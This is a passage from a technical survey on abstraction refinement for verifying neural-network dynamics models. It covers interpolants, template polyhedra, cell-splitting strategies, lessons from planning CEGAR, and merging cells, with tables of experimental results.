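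Simplicity alone doesn't help in the running example, because x < 3 and x < 4 are both single inequalities. A second heuristic, looking for one condition that works at every step of the path, is more useful here. If a path from A to U has k states in between, a common cut has to be above everything reachable from A in up to k steps, and no higher than any state that can reach U in up to k steps. This allows cuts from 3 to 6.375 for k = 1, from 3.5 to 5.469 for k = 2, and from 3.75 to 5.242 for k = 3. The endpoints are the two diverging sequences, so the range closes in on the window from both sides as k grows.

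The midpoint of the range is 4.6875 for k = 1 and about 4.48 for k = 2, and both complete the proof. Any point at a fixed fraction of the way across the range, excluding the two ends, falls in the window once k is large enough. But a common condition may fail to carry over from one step to the next. For k = 2, x < 3.5 works at both steps, yet f maps 3.4 to 3.7. When this happens, Albarghouthi and McMillan go back to separate conditions for each step. They don't prove that the whole refinement loop terminates.

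The method still proved all 30 small programs in a test with a limit of 60 seconds per program. The model checkers CPAchecker and Ufo proved 17 each, and InvGen, a tool that searches for invariants directly, proved 21 in its default configuration.

The time needed to find simple interpolants depends on the number of cases. On a formula with 2^20 combinations of cases and a one-line interpolant, the new method took 1.4 seconds and the solver Z3 took 160. On a program with few execution paths, the new method took 7.3 seconds to handle 12 iterations of a loop, and a version of Z3 that produces interpolants took 0.47. However, the new method's interpolant had 2 symbols and Z3's had 447. A ReLU path has many cases, so it should be more like the first test, provided that a simple interpolant exists. *Simple Interpolants for Linear Arithmetic* (Scholl, Pigorsch and colleagues, 2014) continues this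 approach by minimizing the number of linear constraints.

### Choosing directions for template polyhedra

Interpolants can also refine an abstraction without splitting any cells. *Counterexample-guided Refinement of Template Polyhedra* (Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues, 2017) does this for hybrid systems and is the closest continuous counterpart to the software methods.

A template is a finite list of directions. The template polyhedron around a set has one inequality d·x ≤ c for each direction d, where c is the smallest value that holds for the whole set. A box is a template polyhedron whose directions run along the axes. If the template lacks a necessary direction, the polyhedron includes too many states and a false path can appear.

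Bogomolov and colleagues take the missing directions from interpolants. Their systems switch between modes, and in each mode the velocity can be any vector from a fixed convex set. After finding a false path, they solve one convex optimization problem, which gives a half-space interpolant for each mode on the path. They add each half-space's direction, without its constant, to the template for that mode and recompute the abstraction.

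Discarding the constant is safe. If a set lies inside a half-space, the tightest half-space around it with the same direction lies inside the original one. So the new template polyhedra stay within the interpolants all along the path, and the path is impossible in the new abstraction. This one refinement also removes every other false path through the same sequence of modes, however long the system stays in each.

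The experiments tested the method on a cruise controller for a line of cars, a protocol that synchronizes clocks over a network (TTEthernet), and Fischer's protocol, which prevents two processes from using a resource at the same time. The comparison tool, PHAVer, computes with exact polyhedra. The table shows results for safe systems with linear constraints when the method starts from an empty template.

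| System | False paths | Directions added | Time on failed abstractions (s) | Final abstraction (s) | PHAVer (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischer, 4 processes | 259 | 440 | 33 | 0.14 | 135 |
| Fischer, 5 processes | 1,379 | 2,335 | 857 | 0.76 | 78,807 |
| Cruise control, 6 cars | 160 | 160 | 42 | 0.74 | 1,455 |
| Cruise control, 7 cars | 384 | 384 | 569 | 4.22 | none in 24 hours |
| TTEthernet, 17 components | 577 | 578 | 239 | 1.27 | none in 24 hours |

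Finding the interpolants took at most about two seconds in these runs. The tool spent nearly all its time on abstractions that turned out to be too coarse, partly because it rebuilt the whole abstraction after each refinement.

Starting with more directions often slowed the analysis. On the four-process Fischer system, using octagon directions meant 32,768 directions across all modes, and the failed abstractions took 1,190 seconds instead of 33. The octagon version also timed out on cruise control with five or more cars. Bogomolov and colleagues report that the runs that timed out never found a false path. The extra precision kept producing new regions, which stopped the analysis from settling. Starting with octagon directions was faster for some unsafe systems because the analysis reached the real failure without refinement.

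Templates don't guarantee termination, and the running example shows one reason. In one dimension, the only directions are up and down, so the template is complete from the start. If we treat each application of f as a switch, the tightest bounds after successive steps are 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on, the same as the strongest interpolants. If we keep the direction but recompute the constant, we can no longer choose a looser bound such as 4.

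The method also relies on the states reachable along a sequence of modes forming a convex set, which is why half-space interpolants exist. Bogomolov and colleagues expect difficulties even with affine dynamics, because the velocity then depends on the state and the reachable regions over time are no longer convex. A discrete-time ReLU model avoids this problem if we treat each activation pattern as a mode, since f is then affine in each mode. But each refinement then covers only one sequence of patterns, and even the two-dimensional runway system has tens of thousands of affine pieces.

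### Smooth activations

Farkas' lemma doesn't apply directly to a network with tanh neurons, because no activation pattern makes them linear. The simplest remedy is to divide each neuron's input range into pieces and enclose tanh between two straight lines on each piece. The enclosure includes every behavior of the real network, and possibly others. If the path is still impossible under the enclosure, any interpolant computed from the enclosure is also an interpolant for the real path.

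If the enclosed path is possible, the lines may be too loose, and we need smaller pieces. A straight line between two points on the tanh curve whose inputs are w apart differs from the curve by at most about 0.096w², so halving a piece divides this bound by four. Finitely many pieces are enough under the same gap condition as for repeated halving. Two pieces represent a ReLU neuron exactly, while the number needed for tanh depends on how narrow the gap is and how many steps the error accumulates over.

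Interpolants can also be curved. *Nonlinear Craig Interpolant Generation over Unbounded Domains by Separating Semialgebraic Sets* (2024) separates sets defined by polynomial inequalities. Since tanh is not a polynomial, we would first have to enclose it between polynomials. Polynomial bounds might need fewer pieces than straight lines, but an analysis that stores cells as polyhedra couldn't use a curved cut. The paper also cites work from 2022 that trains a neural network to serve as the interpolant, whether or not the system being verified contains one.

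### Interpolants of trained networks

Recent research computes interpolants of trained networks, but uses them to explain the networks' decisions. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) starts with one input and the class the network assigns it. The first part of the formula fixes every feature of the input to its actual value. The second part encodes the network and requires it to choose a different class. The two parts contradict each other, so the interpolant describes a region around the input where the network is certain to choose the same class.

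They compared five kinds of interpolant, from strongest to weakest. The table shows averages for a network that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features and one that classifies handwritten digits. A feature is freed when the interpolant no longer fixes it to its original value.

| Interpolant | Features freed, heart | Inequalities, heart | Inequalities, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0% | 20.1 | 927.3 |
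| Strong | 97% | 51.0 | 209.0 |
| Middle | 100% | 51.0 | 209.0 |
| Weak | 100% | 51.0 | 209.0 |
| Weakest | 100% | 198.2 | 67,330.6 |

The strongest kind only repeats the original input, which is an extreme case of the failure to generalize seen in the sequence 3, 3.5, 3.75. The weakest kind covers more inputs but can require an enormous formula. The middle kind places the boundary the way t = 0.5 does in the running example.

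Each interpolant took about 0.04 seconds to compute for the heart network and 10 seconds for the digit network. Interpolants for refinement would probably take longer, because fixing the whole input, as was done here, makes the proof much easier. On a false path, the first part covers a whole cell, where many activation patterns may be possible.

The size of the formulas would also be a problem. The three middle kinds have roughly one inequality per hidden neuron, and the networks have 50 and 200 hidden neurons. If every inequality became a predicate, one refinement could cut a cell into a huge number of pieces. Removing all unnecessary inequalities reduced the strong interpolants for the heart network from 51.0 to 3.8 inequalities on average, but took 17 seconds instead of 0.04. On the larger networks, this step didn't finish within the two-hour limit for each dataset.

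*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses information about which neurons are on or off to speed up the proof. For each ReLU, the method can rule out one of the two cases or set which one the solver tries first. Refinement could use the same idea, because bounds on a cell often show that some neurons never switch inside it.

Neither of these methods, nor the one for retrained networks, uses interpolants to refine an abstraction of learned dynamics. No published method seems to do so, although one may exist under another name. The necessary parts exist for small ReLU models, but nobody appears to have tested whether interpolants from a network stay simple enough over several steps to be useful as cuts.

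## How many abstract states each kind of split adds

The number of cells a refinement adds depends on the cut and on where the analysis applies it. Suppose a system has four state variables, divided into 5, 5, 2 and 1 ranges, which gives a grid of 50 cells.

| Refinement | New cells | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cut one cell in two | 1 | 51 |
| Halve all four sides of one cell | 15 | 65 |
| Cut the first variable everywhere | 10 | 60 |
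| Cut the third variable everywhere | 25 | 75 |
| Cut the fourth variable everywhere | 50 | 100 |
| Halve all four sides of every cell | 750 | 800 |

Halving all n sides of a cell adds 2^n − 1 cells. A predicate that applies everywhere adds one cell for each cell its boundary crosses. The first variable has five ranges, so a cut inside one of them splits a fifth of the cells. The fourth variable has only one range, so a cut there splits every cell and doubles the total.

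Some rules add several predicates at once. Concretization exclusion adds two for each variable, which can increase this grid to 7 × 7 × 4 × 3 = 588 cells. Witness splitting adds at most one predicate for each variable, which gives at most 6 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 216 cells.

A set of p predicates can produce up to 2^p cells, or about 10^24 for 80 predicates. But thresholds on the same variable divide it into ranges, so most combinations are impossible. With 20 thresholds on each of four variables, the 80 predicates produce 21^4 = 194,481 cells. One more threshold adds 9,261 cells, whereas a local cut adds one.

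### Storing the cuts in a tree

A binary tree is a natural way to store local cuts. The root is the whole state space, each cut gives one cell two children, and the leaves are the current cells. To find the cell that contains a state, we start at the root and check one cut at each level.

*Counterexample-Guided Cartesian Abstraction Refinement for Classical Planning* (Seipp and Helmert, 2018) uses such a tree. Classical planning looks for a sequence of actions from an initial state to a goal when the effect of each action is known exactly. The refinement loop is almost the same as for safety, with the goal in place of the unsafe set. Each cell is a Cartesian set, which lists the allowed values of each variable separately, much as a box does. Every split adds exactly one cell. Pattern databases, another common abstraction in planning, keep some variables and drop the rest, so each refinement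 at least doubles the number of cells.

After a split, only the edges into and out of the split cell can change. In planning, the new edges take little time to compute, because Seipp and Helmert need to check only the variable they have just cut. In a neural network, however, cutting one input can change the bounds on every output, so the analysis has to bound the network again on both pieces. If it has stored the bounds for the other cells, it only has to compare them with the new boundary. A local cut therefore needs two new bounds, while a predicate that crosses all 50 cells needs 100.

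The disadvantage of a tree is that the loop may have to find the same cut many times. Suppose we add a second variable y that never changes to the running example and divide it into five ranges. This gives 15 cells and five copies of the false path A→B→U. A local rule needs five rounds to cut all the copies of B at 4.6875, while the global predicate x < 4.6875 cuts them all in one round. Both end with 20 cells. But if the initial states occupy only one range of y, the local rule stops at 16 cells, while the global predicate still produces 20.

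Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Planning and Optimization*, give an example with a truck and two packages. The tree first separates the states in which package A has arrived, then divides the rest by the truck's position. It then has to distinguish "A is at the start" from "A is in the truck" once for each truck position, which makes four splits and five cells in total. Three global predicates could make the same distinctions but would give six cells, because they also divide the states in which A has arrived.

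One compromise is to remember earlier cuts and try them first in each new failing cell. This avoids the work of finding the same cut again, but still requires the extra rounds of model checking.

### Storing predicates globally or along a path

With a global set of predicates, a cell is a list of true and false values, one for each predicate. Each new predicate applies everywhere, so the loop never has to add it again for another region, but it may also split cells unrelated to the false path. Vinzent and colleagues limit the number of extra cells by building only those reachable from the initial states in the abstraction.

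They also reuse results from earlier rounds. If there was no edge between two cells, there is none between their pieces. If an edge had a witness, that witness still proves an edge from the piece containing it to the piece containing its successor. Only the remaining possible edges need new solver queries. This made witness splitting faster on 17 problems, though often only slightly.

Lazy abstraction, which Henzinger and colleagues introduced for programs in 2002, keeps predicates only at the points in the tree of paths that need them. When a path is found to be spurious, the analysis adds predicates from a suitable point on that path onwards and rebuilds only the part of the tree below that point. The same region can therefore have different predicates at different points in the tree.

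The path A→B→B→U visits B twice. The strongest interpolants are x < 3 at the first visit and x < 3.5 at the second. Lazy abstraction can store one predicate at each visit, while a global predicate set would split B at both x = 3 and x = 3.5, making three cells.

However, a predicate stored at one point doesn't help at another. The search can stop following a path only if all the states at the new point lie within those at an earlier one. The interval [2,3.5) doesn't lie within [2,3), so the search continues with 3.75, 3.875 and so on. If the first visit uses x < 4 instead, the next states are [3,4), which lie within [2,4), and the search stops.

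Lazy abstraction may save less on learned dynamics than on programs, because a learned model applies the same function at every step. Each line of a program can have its own predicates, but for a learned model the analysis would have to keep separate predicates for different time steps or regions of the state space.

### Why fewer cells can take longer

A large cell usually contains the switching points of many neurons, which makes each query about the network harder. Suppose 40 neurons switch at evenly spaced points along one variable, and a solver tries every on/off combination of the neurons that switch inside a cell. The table shows how many combinations it has to try.

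| Cells | Combinations per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| 5 | 256 | 1,280 |
| 10 | 16 | 160 |
| 20 | 4 | 80 |
| 40 | 2 | 80 |
| 80 | 1 or 2 | 120 |

A better solver would rule out most combinations as impossible, since 40 switching points divide a line into only 41 pieces. If its running time were proportional to the number of pieces, extra cells would never save time. A cut makes the queries faster overall only if the two new cells together take less time than the original cell did.

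With real policies, running time also reaches a minimum. Vinzent and colleagues describe experiments from 2022 in which they chose the predicates by hand and varied their number. On the 8-puzzle, running time was lowest at an intermediate number of predicates. With fewer, the solver had to handle large input regions, which was especially slow for larger networks. The coarse cells also did not show that the policy reaches only part of the state space. With more predicates, the number of cells grew so much that running time rose exponentially.

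A refinement loop that starts with no predicates must first get through the slow part of this curve. On one problem with eight blocks and 64 neurons per layer, the loop completed only five rounds in 12 hours and reached 14 predicates. With 16 neurons per layer, it proved the policy safe using 64 predicates. Temporary neuron splits could make the early rounds faster without adding cells to the graph.

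The shape of the cells also affects how much storage and computation they need. A box in n dimensions takes 2n numbers to store, and checking whether two boxes overlap takes n comparisons. The same check requires a linear program for slanted cells, and a linear program can't handle the curved cells that support-vector splits produce.

Planning has a similar problem with cells of arbitrary shape. Seipp and Helmert consider an abstraction that stores cells as decision diagrams, which often have 10,000 or more nodes. Checking for one edge between two such cells can take 100 million steps, and refinement may need millions of checks. For Cartesian cells, each check takes time proportional only to the total number of values the variables can have.

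Edges also take up memory, and a few cells can have a great many of them. *New Flaw Search Strategies in CEGAR for Cartesian Abstractions* (Pozo, Torralba and Linares López, 2026) limits the number of edges instead of cells, because the number of cells that fit in memory varies widely between problems.

### Comparing splits when the dynamics are known

Actions in classical planning have exact effects, so it is possible to test splitting rules there without errors from loose transitions. The planner follows an abstract path from the single initial state until a step fails. At that point there is only one reached state, s, and the failure-leading states form a Cartesian set c. Since s is not in c, at least one variable has a value in s that it never has in c, and cutting on that variable always separates s from c.

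If there are several such variables, Seipp and Helmert choose the one with the smallest share of its original values left in the cell, so they keep cutting variables they have already cut. In preliminary tests, this clearly beat both a random choice and the opposite rule. They put the irrelevant values on the same side as s, whereas the heuristic for circuits groups irrelevant states with those that lead to failure. The equivalent cut in the running example would be at 6.375 instead of 3. But Seipp and Helmert aim to estimate the remaining cost of reaching the goal, and the best cut for that may differ from the best cut for a safety proof.

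The evaluation covered 1,667 planning tasks, with up to 15 minutes for refinement and 30 minutes in total. If refinement didn't find a plan, an ordinary search used the abstraction to estimate the remaining cost from each state. One Cartesian abstraction solved 682 tasks, compared with 860 for a collection of pattern databases, even though a single pattern database grows much faster with each refinement. Several smaller Cartesian abstractions, each for a different part of the task, solved 790. Adding few abstract states per split is not enough if each new state adds little information. To verify safety, one could similarly divide the unsafe set into parts and build a separate abstraction to rule out each part.

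The choice of cell may matter even more than the choice of variable. In *New Refinement Strategies for Cartesian Abstractions*, Speck and Seipp (2022) compared five combinations of cell and variable choice on 1,827 tasks from 65 domains. The original rule follows one cheapest abstract path and repairs the first failure. The others follow all the cheapest paths and choose which failure to repair. The table shows how many tasks refinement solved alone and how many it solved with a later search.

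| Failure repaired | Variable cut | Refinement alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on one path | Most refined | 499 | 802 |
| Furthest from the goal | Most refined | 345 | 780 |
| Nearest the goal | Most refined | 382 | 792 |
| Nearest the goal | Repairs most failures | 393 | 797 |
| All, nearest first | Repairs most failures | 534 | 812 |

Finding every failure but repairing only one took too much time. Repairing failures in batches made the search worthwhile and often produced abstractions less than a tenth the size of those from the original rule. Changing how to choose the variable made a much smaller difference, from 382 to 393.

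Speck and Seipp also prove that a poor choice of which failure to repair can make the abstraction arbitrarily larger. In their example, many paths look equally good in a three-cell abstraction, but only one is real. A rule that checks all of them finds the real path at once, but one that repairs false paths first may split off n more cells before finding it, where n can be arbitrarily large.

This proof is less informative about safe systems, where no real path to failure exists and the loop has to remove all the false ones. The experiment has the same limitation, because solving a task means finding a real plan, which corresponds to finding a real path to failure.

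Pozo and colleagues tested a wider range of rules on 1,260 tasks from 42 domains. They followed abstract paths backwards from the goal as well as forwards, and looked for further failures after the first. Each entry gives the number of tasks solved by refinement alone, then the number solved with search. The random rows are averages over ten runs.

| Rule | Forwards | Backwards |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | 173 / 416 | 133 / 451 |
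| Random split | 104 / 395 | 154 / 443 |
| Most refined variable | 159 / 410 | 145 / 429 |
| Least refined variable | 97 / 395 | 106 / 426 |

The choice of variable matters here. The last two rules both examine failures along the whole path, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the gap between 159 and 97. Extra computation may explain part of the gap between the first-failure rule and the random one, because the first-failure rule can stop at the first failure.

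When a search followed refinement, working backwards solved more tasks under every rule in the table. During refinement alone, it solved fewer with the first-failure and most-refined rules but more with the other two. The results for refinement alone are more relevant to safety proofs, which have no later search. No rule was best in every domain. The best single rule solved 173 tasks during refinement, while choosing the best rule for each task in hindsight, from these and several similar rules, would have solved 201.

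Some of these lessons should carry over to learned dynamics. Repairing several failures per round would reduce the number of model-checking rounds, and running a network on individual states to find those failures is fast. A cut that removes several false paths also seems preferable. Preferring variables that the loop has already cut is riskier, because a network's bounds may stay loose until the analysis cuts a neglected dimension. Velocity was such a dimension in the camera benchmark, although cutting all dimensions at once usually did worse there than cutting only the widest.

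Other results from planning may not carry over to learned dynamics models, because planning tasks have exact edges and finitely many states, and in them one cut along a variable always separates the reached state from the states that lead to failure.

### Merging cells again

Some cuts stop being useful after later refinements, and merging the cells on either side can reduce the number of abstract states. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) merges cells while training neural certificates for systems with random disturbances. The certificate is a function that is small on the initial states, large on the unsafe states, and decreases on average along trajectories until they reach the goal or the unsafe set. It gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal without first entering the unsafe set.

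The method bounds the certificate on every cell and trains the certificate to remove violations of its conditions. At regular intervals, it splits only the K cells with the worst violations. It also merges neighbouring cells whose bounds satisfy the conditions with some margin. The table compares it with an earlier method by Neustroev and colleagues, for a required probability of 0.95. Geometric Brownian motion is a standard random process that can have any number of dimensions.

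| System | Cells, earlier method | Time (s) | Cells, Kong and colleagues | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2-D | 49,306 | 129 | 9,227 | 423 |
| Brownian motion, 2-D | 92,911 | 54 | 607 | 14 |
| Brownian motion, 3-D | 434,186 | out of memory | 7,319 | 640 |
| Brownian motion, 5-D | not run | – | 342,208 | 114,282 |

On the pendulum, the new method used less than a fifth as many cells but took more than three times as long. In five dimensions, it still needed about 32 hours. Kong and colleagues don't test merging separately, so the lower cell count may come mostly from splitting fewer cells or from the different training method.

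Merging carries little risk for this kind of certificate, because the method checks each condition cell by cell. If the bounds on a merged cell are too loose, the violation shows up in training and the method can split the cell again. But in a transition graph, merging can bring back a false path. In the running example, bisecting B gave the cells [2,4), [4,6) and [6,10). Merging the first two restores the path A→[2,6)→[6,10)→U, which the cut at 4 had removed. Merging the last two is harmless, because [2,4) is still an invariant.

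We can merge two cells without creating a path to failure if the graph has no path from the initial cells to either of them, or no path from either of them to the unsafe set. The merged cell should keep the edges of both originals, since new bounds computed on the larger cell might be loose and add edges that neither original had.

If the loop merges other cells, it can repeatedly cut a cell to remove a false path and then merge the pieces again. The loop might then never end, even in a finite system, because the usual termination proof relies on the number of cells growing every round. Allowing only a fixed number of these riskier merges would restore the guarantee that the loop ends.
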